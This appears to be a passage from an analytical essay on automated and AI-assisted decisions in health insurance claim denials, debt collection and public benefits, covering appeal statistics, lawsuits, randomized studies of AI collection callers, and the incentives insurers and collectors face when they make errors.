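In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna disputes that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give ProPublica further details.

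Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that uses no algorithm, AI or machine learning. It says the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and runs only after the patient has been treated. Most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied, because doctors in Cigna's network are not supposed to bill them for it. Cigna is right that PxDx is a rule and not AI in the usual sense, but checking claims against a list of codes can also produce errors.

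Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and Cigna refused again, this time because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though documenting one would normally require a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim used to cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills without checking them. If a test costs $250 and a review costs $300, paying is cheaper even when the test was unnecessary. Once software like PxDx reduces the cost of a denial to almost nothing, the payer saves about $250 by refusing. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials. Even if all of them won, the payer in this example would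 still save an average of $237.50 per denial.

Denying a claim can be good for everyone when the test is unnecessary, and Cigna cites research finding that vitamin D tests don't improve treatment for most people. But the insurer saves just as much when the denial is wrong. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated in a presentation that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, though it had also warned in the presentation of "a negative customer experience".

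Cigna says it doesn't profit from denials because the savings go to its clients, such as employers. This is largely true for plans that employers fund themselves. But under those plans the employer, as the buyer, gains from a wrong denial while the employee or the doctor loses. An insurer that keeps its clients' costs down also has an advantage in winning their business.

### How many denials people appeal

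No public figures separate denials that involved software from other denials, so national statistics only describe denials in general. The most complete statistics cover individual plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million. Among the largest insurers, the rate ranged from 8% at Elevance Health to 25% at Oscar Health.

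Patients appealed about 263,000 of those denials, or 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its published counts give 63%. Patients can sometimes take a failed appeal to an independent reviewer, but did so in only about 4% of cases. In an earlier KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a right to an outside appeal.

Only 5% of the reasons that insurers gave for the 85 million denials were lack of medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and 36% were "other". Insurers also later paid some denied claims under a new claim number. A denial rate of 19% therefore doesn't mean that insurers refused to cover 19% of care.

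Medicare Advantage figures cover a different kind of denial, in which the insurer refuses prior authorization, the approval required before a patient gets a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and won at least a partial reversal in 80.7% of those appeals.

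Someone comparing insurers by these denial rates could easily draw the wrong conclusion. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest rate of any large insurer, and Elevance only 4.2%. But Elevance asks for prior authorization three times as often. Multiplying KFF's two figures gives the number of denials for every 100 members:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
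| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

By this count, members of three of the four insurers were about equally likely to get a denial, and Centene's members got almost three times as many. Some of that difference may reflect how sick the members were.

People report appealing denials far more often than the claims data suggest. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. About 21% said that in the past year an insurer had denied care a doctor recommended for them or a family member, and about half of those had challenged the decision.

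KFF counts claims, most of which are for small amounts or have clerical problems that the patient never hears about, while the Commonwealth Fund counts households that remember a denial. The Commonwealth Fund also includes prior authorization, where a denial can prevent treatment. If an insurer denies ten claims from one family, the doctor's office might correct the codes on nine, and the family might appeal the tenth, for a $1,000 scan. The family would then have a 10% appeal rate in the claims data, but a survey would count it as a household that appealed. Some survey respondents probably also count a phone complaint as an appeal.

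### Why reversal rates don't measure errors

The best-known claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90% error rate, comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of claim denials were reversed when patients appealed, according to Zachary's (2026) summary of the complaint in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the 90% claim was circulating again as breaking news in September 2026.

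The 90% figure in the complaint is a reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that end in the patient's favor. It covers only the patients who appealed, about 0.2% according to the complaint. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the software's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

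More generally, let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *v* the reversal rate. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of denials that were wrong lies between

*av* and 1 − *a*(1 − *v*)

The same calculation works for the other figures. The last row uses KFF's data on traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorization for only a few services.

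| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealth complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 37% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

The Medicare Advantage figures are more informative because more people appealed, but the range is still very wide. Even the lower limit, 9.3% of 4.1 million denials, is about 380,000 reversed decisions in a year.

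The range would narrow if we assumed that people mostly appeal when they have a good case. Denials that weren't appealed would then be less likely to be wrong than those that were, so the reversal rate would be the highest possible error rate. For Medicare Advantage, the range would be 9.3% to 80.7%. The assumption is plausible when doctors decide which denials are worth appealing. It is less plausible when patients are too ill to appeal, and many people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference or doubted that they had the right.

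Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. Millam lost twice before she won, and if she had given up after the second appeal, her denial would have counted as correct in the records. Conversely, KFF points out that a reversal may only mean that the doctor left out a document the first time. An insurer might also give in to anyone who appeals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, explained the reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" An insurer that approved every appealed claim would have a reversal rate of 100%, whatever the merits of the claims.

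Politicians have made the same mistake as the people sharing the 90% figure. After the PxDx story, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a House committee, wrote to Cigna about a reversal rate of about 80% on prior authorization denials. According to ProPublica, she suggested that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, PxDx was probably making patients pay for care that their insurance should have covered. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the figure, because PxDx doesn't handle prior authorization and the patients who appealed may have had much stronger cases than those who didn't.

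### What would give a human baseline

Measuring errors requires checking a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for Medicare Advantage denials from one week in June 2019. Experts who read the files concluded that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That error rate is serious, but far below the 80% that reversal rates seem to imply.

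The inspectors didn't compare software with people, so there is still no human baseline. An insurer could measure one by randomly assigning similar claims to reviewers who use the software and reviewers who don't. Independent doctors would then judge a sample of the decisions without knowing which group they came from. The sample would have to include approvals, since a system that approves everything makes no wrong denials. For nH Predict, the insurer could show the predicted date to only some of its case managers, then compare the two groups' patients on how many returned to the hospital and how well they could look after themselves a few months later.

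Insurers have the data and staff to run such tests, but they have little reason to publish the results, and customers can't ask for results they don't know about.

### Whether patients leave

In the Commonwealth Fund survey, nearly nine in ten people who had experienced a denial held their insurer responsible, though many also blamed the health care system. For the market to punish the insurer, some of these patients would have to leave, and losing them would have to hurt the insurer financially.

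Medicare Advantage members can change plans every year, and many do. In *Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Enrollees Dually Eligible for Medicaid*, Mackleby, Liu and Trish (2026) used enrollment records to follow people who hadn't moved away and whose plan was still available. Among members who weren't also on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, 13.4% switched to another Medicare Advantage plan in 2022, up from 9.9% in 2016. Only 0.9% moved to traditional Medicare. Among people with full Medicaid benefits, who could switch more often during the year, 22.5% changed plans and 3.7% moved to traditional Medicare.

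These records don't show why people moved, and a cheaper premium or a better dental benefit may explain many of the moves. University of Michigan's *What makes someone leave a Medicare Advantage plan?* (2025) describes a study that comes closer to showing their reasons. Geoffrey Hoffman and colleagues linked the survey answers of about 3,600 Medicare Advantage members to their later enrollment. Members who had trouble getting care or were unhappy with its quality were more likely to leave their plan, but dissatisfaction with cost made no overall difference. Those who had trouble getting care were especially likely to return to traditional Medicare.

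Poor service does drive some members away, which supports the optimists about competition. Holly Hennessy, Millam's daughter, refused to buy a Medicare Advantage plan from a friend when she turned 65 because of what had happened to her mother. When friends tell her their UnitedHealthcare plan is wonderful, she replies, "Until you need the big stuff." But most members don't need expensive care in a given year, so they have no such experience to go on.

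Going back to traditional Medicare can also be expensive. It has no limit on what patients pay out of pocket, so most people want a private supplement, known as Medigap. In many states a Medigap insurer can turn down someone who is ill and has been in Medicare Advantage, so the people with the best reason to leave Medicare Advantage may be the least able to. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice, since Mackleby and colleagues found no sign that differences in states' Medigap protections explained the switching patterns.

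Even when patients leave, the insurer may not lose money. In the Michigan study, members in poor health were more than twice as likely as others to report trouble getting care. Suppose the government pays an insurer $1,500 a month for a member whose care costs $2,200. If she leaves because of a denial, the insurer stops losing $700 a month. The government pays more for sicker members, which reduces this effect, but the insurer still loses money on anyone whose care costs more than the payment.

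High customer turnover also gives an insurer less reason to pay for care that will mainly save money for the next insurer. In *Corporate Moral Hazard in U.S. Health Insurance*, a University of Maryland dissertation, Chughtai (2025) tested whether commercial insurers deny more claims as members near 65, when they move to Medicare. She used about 7 million outpatient claim lines from New Hampshire between 2018 and 2023. After adjusting for patients' health, the type of procedure and who billed for it, she found that denial rates rose by about 2.1 percentage points at age 60 and fell by 8.6 points at 65, when the data switch from commercial to Medicare Advantage plans.

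The rise at 60 isn't good evidence of a strategy. Chughtai kept only procedures whose denial rate was at least 10 points higher among people aged 60 to 64 than among people aged 55 to 59. Some procedures will pass that test by chance, so a study of the selected procedures will find a rise. When she included all procedures as a check, the rise at 60 disappeared and the fall at 65 shrank to 5.8 points. The remaining finding is that commercial plans in New Hampshire denied more of these claims than Medicare Advantage plans did.

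Chughtai's interviews with 23 people, most of them senior staff at insurers or their contractors, are more suggestive. A former medical director said members stayed for about three years on average, and that a member being near that mark could influence decisions about expensive claims. Another executive said some outside companies that review claims let the insurer turn the denial rate up or down. If so, the insurer can set the software's strictness according to how much dissatisfaction it will tolerate. Most interviewees said they had no evidence that their own organizations raised denials before members moved to Medicare. Because Chughtai found interviewees through her professional contacts, the interviews can't show how common any of this is.

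### The lawsuits

The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The case then turned to whether UnitedHealth had kept the promises in its policies, including that doctors would make coverage decisions.

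In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to hand over many internal documents. Becker's reports that they include all documents analyzing or discussing nH Predict, records of how the company evaluated and paid its case managers and medical directors, and documents on the savings it expected when it bought NaviHealth. The plaintiffs did not get the software's source code. If UnitedHealth ever measured the tool's accuracy, the plaintiffs may now have the results, though the public may not see them.

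The case is still far from a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota later gave the plaintiffs until September 2026 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The two sides also disagree about damages. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because of how the company handled claims, so even those who never had a claim refused lost money when they bought the plan. UnitedHealth wants to add the defense that courts can't reassess prices that insurers have filed with regulators.

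Patients also sued Humana in 2023 over its use of nH Predict. That case hasn't produced a public finding on the tool's accuracy either.

The California lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx ended after three years without a ruling on whether the denials were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company's argument that the suit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of the process. According to the docket kept by Georgetown Law, both sides filed a joint agreement on August 12, 2026, and the court dismissed the case the next day. A joint filing often means a settlement, but the docket lists no terms.

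### Medicare's own trial

On January 1, 2026, the government began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which people join partly to avoid such checks. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. It excludes emergency care and other care that patients can't safely wait for.

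Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have a contractor review the bill before Medicare pays it. The contractors use AI to help with reviews, but a licensed clinician has to make any decision to refuse payment. Bair (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that the software can still shape the outcome, for example by choosing which requests get extra scrutiny. Software trained on past payments could also underestimate the needs of patients who previously had trouble getting care.

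Some insurers use software that can approve requests but not deny them. Executives told Chughtai that their system immediately approves requests that meet the policy and sends the rest to a nurse and then, if necessary, to a doctor. The software's own mistakes are therefore wrong approvals, which cost the insurer money and give it a reason to look for them. This protects patients less if the doctors are as hurried as those who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

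Medicare pays the WISeR contractors a percentage of the reduction in spending that it attributes to preventing wasteful care. It adjusts the payment for quality, including how often appeals succeed, how quickly and clearly the contractor explains its decisions, and whether patients still urgently need care afterwards. Whether those adjustments outweigh the gain from wrong denials depends on how many people appeal. A contractor that gets 20% of the savings would earn $1,000 by wrongly refusing a $5,000 procedure. In 2022, 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare led to an appeal. If that rate held and every appeal against a wrong denial succeeded, Medicare would have to deduct about $15,600 for each successful appeal to cancel the contractor's gain. The other quality measures might catch some of the wrong denials that nobody appeals.

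Requiring prior authorization for non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and Medicare extended the requirement nationwide after concluding that it had maintained patients' access and quality of care. WISeR has no published results yet. Bair wants Medicare to make each contractor disclose, at least to Medicare and ideally to the public, whether its AI extracts documentation, sorts requests or recommends decisions. He also wants contractors to name the exact coverage rule behind every refusal, and Medicare to measure patients' pain and mobility as well as spending. He argues that Medicare should also track how long doctors wait for payment, because a practice that waits too long may stop offering the treatment, which would not appear in the denial figures.

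## Debt collection

Debt collectors, like the contractors in Medicare's trial, often earn a percentage of the money they affect. Software that phones borrowers can fail in two ways. It can persuade fewer people to pay what they owe, which costs the lender money. It can also press people to pay debts they settled long ago or never had, which wastes their time, worries them, and may even bring the collector a payment. Economists have measured the first failure carefully, but the second is much harder for lenders to see, and there is little evidence on it.

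### AI callers at a Chinese lender

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on repayment. It studies a large Chinese online lender whose customers are mostly young, and most of them pay 24% annual interest, the legal maximum. The company has used AI callers since 2018 and starts phoning on the second day after a missed payment. Borrowers can easily tell that the AI's voice is a machine's. The AI confirms the borrower's name, states the debt and usually asks for payment within two hours. It then sorts the reply into one of seven types and answers from a script. If the borrower yells at it or says something that fits none of the types, it moves to its closing words.

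The company's rules created two tests. Under the first rule, the AI kept nearly all debts with at most 300 yuan (about $42) of outstanding principal, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cut-off almost certainly comes from whether the AI or a person makes the calls. The researchers measured each borrower's repayment as a share of the overdue amount, discounting later payments.

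Borrowers whom the company left with the AI had repaid 4 percentage points less on the first day of calls than those assigned to human callers, and 9 points less after a month. The early gap was probably larger than measured, because the AI also made the first calls on about 80% of the debts just above the cut-off. After a year the gap was still about 5 points. It had narrowed partly because the human callers largely stopped trying after the first month, while the AI went on calling almost twice a day. The gap was widest among borrowers with poor credit scores, who presumably needed more than a reminder.

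The second test was a proper experiment. Each month the company set aside a random 10% of its larger new cases, and the researchers looked at those borrowers in this group who had missed a payment for the second time. The AI called half of them for four days before people took over, and people called the other half throughout. By day 5 the borrowers who had started with the AI had repaid 12 percentage points less. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but after a year it was still 0.7.

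Four days of AI calls also seem to have made borrowers less likely to make later payments to the company. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those first called by the AI, who were still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start has this effect. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced caller also repaid less that day, but they caught up within days. This suggests that the AI itself put borrowers off. The check isn't conclusive, though, because even the newest recruits collected far more than the AI, and a person as ineffective as the AI might do the same lasting harm.

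### Why borrowers paid the AI less

The difference showed up in the first call a borrower answered. Calls with the AI were 31 seconds shorter than calls with a person at the same time of day, and borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. They also took a promise to the AI less seriously. Borrowers who promised a person that they would pay were 25 points more likely to do so by the end of the day than those who made no promise. With the AI, the difference was only 13 points. Human callers also phoned more often than the AI, but that explains less than 2 points of a first-day gap of nearly 9.

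One explanation is that letting down a machine is less embarrassing. *AI in Debt Collection* (2026), a study of eleven European countries, is consistent with this. It tested how people react to AI in these calls, using scripted calls from either a human or an AI voice. Participants felt less judged by the AI, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. Debtors might well prefer that, though lenders might not.

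Some of the human callers' advantage came from phoning people who owed nothing. Each borrower at the Chinese company had named two "emergency contacts", typically parents or colleagues, who had no legal duty to repay. Until April 2022, the company's staff were much more likely than the AI to phone these contacts by the fourth day. The company then stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. The calls to parents and colleagues are an externality, and a lender that looks only at repayments would count them as skill. The study's human baseline therefore measures success at collecting money and gives little indication of which kind of caller treated people better.

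### Where the lender kept the AI

People cost more than software, so the company could still have gained by using the AI everywhere. To check this, Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' pay from the money those callers collected. On debts of around 300 yuan, the AI's disadvantage became too small to distinguish from zero after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by their size, people still brought in more than the AI after a year, even with their pay subtracted.

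Whether a person is worth using instead of the AI depends on the size of the debt. Staff who handled the first days of a debt cost the company about 1.16 yuan in fixed pay per minute on the phone. For a rough estimate, suppose a borrower takes five minutes of calls, costing about 5.8 yuan, and a person collects 5 percentage points more of the debt than the AI. On an overdue payment of 100 yuan, the person brings in an extra 5 yuan, slightly less than the calls cost. On the company's average overdue payment of 1,128 yuan, the extra is about 56 yuan. The researchers left out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, which would favor the AI if included, and the cost of developing the software, which would favor people.

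The lender let the AI work alone only on the debts where its weakness cost least, and had people take over the others within days. Each extra error lost the lender money, so *g* in the profit formula was negative. The lender could readily detect these losses because repayments arrive within days and it could run a randomized comparison of borrowers every month. It therefore had a financial reason to limit its use of the AI even without pressure from competitors.

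### Newer AI callers

These calls took place from 2021 to 2023, and the AI followed a script. The company upgraded the AI five times during the study. The biggest improvement raised collections over the first five days by 3 points, but human callers then had harder cases left and collected less on day 6, so the company ended up with about the same amount.

Today's language models can hold a real conversation and are much more persuasive than earlier systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views on British policy questions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points further than people selected for their persuasiveness, so it is risky to assume that AI callers still lag behind human callers. But the conversations were in writing, and people can change their minds about a policy without paying anything, whereas borrowers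 have to hand over money.

In tests on simulated debtors, many models had a different weakness, which was that they gave too much away. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, had 16 models negotiate with debtors played by another model and based on 1,000 real conversations. GPT-4o reached an agreement in 89% of cases, but most models managed less than 75%. Many offered large discounts or accepted small first payments. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models conceded more than human negotiators. These were older models, and a debtor might be quite happy with them. A lender that loses money through generous discounts has good reason to retrain the model, and Yang and colleagues trained one of their own to recover more while keeping debtors satisfied.

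*A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a live test, a month-long trial at a Chinese bank. The bank replaced the scripts of its existing debt collection chatbot with ones written by a language model and reviewed by experts. Over about 600,000 calls, the recovery rate improved by 0.5%. The trial compared one chatbot with another, so it can't show how either would perform relative to human collectors.

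Companies are already using AI to collect debts. *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026) reports a claim by Nutun, a South African collection firm, that its AI agent Zoey made more than 1.8 million calls in a month and collected almost 7 million rand, or about 4 rand per attempted call. The company expects about 230 hours of talk from 90,000 calls a day, or 9 seconds each, so most attempts must reach nobody. The figures don't show how much the same borrowers would have paid after a text message or a call from a person. *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Nutun planned to offer Zoey globally from November 2026 and says the agent supplements its staff rather than replacing them. No published trial seems to have compared language-model callers with human collectors on real debts.

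### Choosing whom to call

Software did better than staff at a different part of the job, choosing whom to call. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which a Dutch collection agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups in June 2020. Staff chose whom to call in one group and an algorithm chose in the other, while the same team made all the calls. The algorithm's group repaid more and received fewer calls. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) attributes part of the algorithm's success to notes that collectors had typed after earlier conversations, which helped predict who would pay and why others hadn't.

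Both sides gained, since the agency collected more money and borrowers received fewer calls. The result doesn't conflict with the Chinese one, because picking the right borrower is a different task from getting that borrower to keep a promise. Picking is a prediction, which the algorithm could learn from thousands of past cases. An agency that replaced its callers with AI might also lose the notes that made the predictions good, unless the AI's own records were as useful.

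### Debts that people don't owe

A 2026 *Wired* article, summarized by Futurism, described a man it called Ben. An AI agent named Eve phoned him for the collection company ProCollect about a $266 dispute with a former landlord, which he had already settled. The agent asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer and wouldn't put him through to a person. For fun, he drew it into a risqué role-play, and after a few minutes it transferred him to a human, who confirmed that the debt was settled.

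Ben's case is only an anecdote, and human collectors also chase settled debts. The mistake probably started in the records. When a borrower stops paying, the lender may hire an agency to collect for a commission or sell the debt, and the buyer may sell it again. The buyer often receives a spreadsheet of names, balances and phone numbers. In a 2013 study of large American debt buyers, the Federal Trade Commission found that they paid about four cents per dollar of debt, and that for most batches they received no account documents at purchase. Sellers often disclaimed responsibility for errors. Later owners can easily end up with no record of an earlier payment or settlement.

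A borrower may choose the lender, but the lender chooses the debt collector, and someone pursued by mistake because their name resembles the borrower's chose neither. Either person can end the relationship only by paying or by successfully disputing the debt.

Estimates of how many demands are wrong vary widely. In the FTC's study, consumers disputed about 3% of the debts that buyers tried to collect themselves, and the buyers said they could verify only about half of the disputed ones. In a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau survey published in 2017, 53% of people whom a creditor or collector had contacted in the past year said that at least one debt was wrong, because it wasn't theirs, belonged to a relative or was for the wrong amount. Attempts to collect a debt that isn't owed have long been the most common debt collection complaint to the bureau. The 3% leaves out people who didn't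 dispute a faulty demand, while the 53% counts anyone who reported even one, including people who were mistaken. Both figures predate AI callers, so they show that the human baseline was already poor.

No published study seems to compare AI and human collectors on wrongful demands. The Chinese experiments measured repayments, and Yang and colleagues scored their models on agreements, money recovered, affordability and the debtor's experience, but not on whether the money was owed. A collection firm could run the same kind of randomized test as an insurer, with auditors checking a sample of accounts against the original lender's files. The sample would need to include people who paid without disputing the debt, since some of them may not have owed it.

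In the scripts, when a borrower told the Chinese lender's AI that they had already repaid, it asked them to check their accounts and referred them to customer service at the end of the call. It could not investigate the claim or accept it. If it reached someone who had never borrowed from the company, a sample script had it explain that their phone number was linked to one of the company's delinquent borrowers.

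A well-designed agent could avoid the second problem. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai collection agent that can speak only sentences its client has approved, so it can't threaten or swear. It must also confirm that it has reached the debtor before it mentions the debt. After training, a small model passed 40 of 43 simulated calls, up from 15, while a larger model passed 37 without that training. An AI like this could be an improvement for debtors, since human collectors on commission come with no guarantee that they won't threaten or swear.

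A collection agent takes the amount owed from the client's records, so it can follow every step of the law while demanding money that the debtor paid last year. Software can also create false debts, as it did in Robodebt, an Australian government scheme.

### Why checking may not pay

A debt collector may leave wrong records uncorrected even when they lose it money, because checking them would cost more. Suppose a company buys 1,000 old debts, of which 50 are already settled or belong to someone else. Getting documents for every account would cost $15 each, or $15,000 in total. If the company skips this, five of the 50 people pay $300 each just to stop the calls, which brings in $1,500. One person sues and wins $1,000 plus $3,000 in legal fees. The company loses $2,500 on those 50 accounts but saves $15,000. With these invented numbers, checking would be cheaper only if at least five of the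 50 sued.

AI could make this problem better or worse. If software could read the sellers' files and check each account for $2, checking all 1,000 accounts would cost $2,000 and would pay for itself even with only one lawsuit. But AI also makes calls cheaper. Suppose a call about an old $60 debt has a one in 200 chance of bringing in the money, so it is worth 30 cents on average. A collector who pays staff $1 per call won't pursue the debt, but at 5 cents per call it is worth phoning many times. Collectors could then pursue small old debts they once ignored, which are likely to have changed hands more often than recent ones. Altur, a startup that sells AI callers, already places over 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to Futurism.

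AI agents also reduce the staff time that a collection firm spends on arguments. A human collector who spends an afternoon arguing with a person who insists that a debt is settled may decide to try someone else, but an AI agent can repeat the argument the next day.

### What restrains collectors

Lenders care what their collectors do, up to a point. A borrower who is a week late is still a customer, and in the Chinese company's data a bad first contact can affect the next twelve payments. Once the company classes a borrower as in default, it won't lend to them again, so it has no future business to protect. Outside agencies take over around the same time. They handled about 60% of its overdue debts between days 26 and 59 and nearly all of them after day 84. In late 2023 they kept 28.8% of what they collected between days 91 and 180, and they earned nothing from a borrower who didn't pay.

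*The Economics of Debt Collection* (Fedaseyeu and Hunt, 2015) argues that lenders hire outside agencies partly to protect their reputations. An agency works for many lenders at once, so its conduct doesn't count against any one of them, and it can be harsher than a lender collecting its own debts would dare to be. In the paper's model, harsher collection can also help borrowers. If enough borrowers would otherwise never repay, the threat of a tough collector can make lenders willing to offer credit that they would have refused. This argument supports pressure only on people who owe money.

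American law tries to restrain debt collectors where the market doesn't. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 bans harassment and false statements, and it generally forbids collectors to discuss a debt with outsiders. It applies mainly to outside collectors, so lenders that call their own borrowers are mostly exempt. Collectors must say in their first communication that they are trying to collect a debt, and the rules presume that more than seven calls in seven days is harassment, as Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note. Anyone who disputes a debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the required notice can stop collection until the collector verifies the debt. Courts often accept very little as verification, sometimes just the creditor's confirmation of the amount, which doesn't help if the creditor's records are wrong.

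A person who sues under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act can recover actual losses, legal fees and up to $1,000 more. Congress set that limit in 1977 and has never raised it. Recovering legal fees makes it feasible to sue over a wrong demand for $266, but most people won't look for a lawyer over a few phone calls.

Collectors can owe more under the telephone-consumer law. It requires consent for many calls that use an artificial voice, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A borrower who gave the lender a phone number has usually consented to calls about the debt, but a stranger who now has that number hasn't, and can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. Ten calls to the wrong person could cost $5,000, so collectors have a strong reason to check phone numbers. The law helps someone in Ben's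 position much less, because he really had dealt with the landlord. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, courts have been free to disagree with the commission's reading of the law.

Public enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 the chief legal officer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of debt collectors, told staff in a memo to halve the bureau's examinations of companies, though the memo kept debt collection on the list of priorities. In May the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including several on debt collection, and in July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half. In August the bureau began considering whether to exempt more collection companies from routine supervision by raising the minimum size at which it applies.

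The statute and the limit on calls still stand, and state attorneys general and private lawyers can still bring cases. But lawsuits start with someone who knows a demand is wrong and is willing to fight it. An examiner can review the files of people who paid or said nothing, which are the cases where a collector makes money from a false debt.

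## Public benefits

Governments collect debts too, and some of the debts they have demanded from benefit claimants never existed. If an unemployment office treats someone badly, they can't claim the same benefit elsewhere. In Hirschman's terms, they have no exit, so they can only use voice, by complaining, appealing, suing or voting. The agency also has no sales to lose. An insurer loses premiums when it drives away a healthy member, but an agency saves money when a claimant gives up.

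Private companies often build the software, but their customer is the benefits agency. A company loses business over errors that harm claimants only if the agency cares about those errors, or if other agencies hear about them and care.

### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service with its own staff and when it should pay a contractor. Their main example is prisons. They start from the fact that no contract can spell out everything the government wants. For instance, a prison contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards, which makes the prison worse without breaking the contract.

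In their model, whoever runs the service can work on cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or on raising quality. A contractor can cut costs without asking and keeps all the savings, but has to negotiate with the government to be paid for better quality, and the two split the gain. A public employee needs permission for either kind of change and shares the gain from both. The employee's share is smaller still if the government could carry out the idea with someone else.

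In this invented example, each idea takes $4 million worth of effort, and the government could get half the value of an employee's idea without the employee. The government and the employee split the other half equally, so the employee receives a quarter of the idea's value.

| Idea | Society's gain | Contractor's gain | Employee's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saves $10 million, lowers quality by $7 million | −$1 million | +$6 million | −$3.25 million |
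| Saves $10 million, quality unchanged | +$6 million | +$6 million | −$1.5 million |
| Raises quality by $10 million after costs | +$6 million | +$1 million | −$1.5 million |

The contractor pursues all three ideas and the employee pursues none. Contracting out therefore works well when cost cuts do little harm or new ideas matter a lot. Public staff do better when cost cuts do serious harm and there is little room for improvement. For simplicity, Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. That assumption doesn't suit benefits, where someone falsely accused of fraud can lose their home. If the first idea lowered quality by $70 million, the contractor would still gain $6 million from it.

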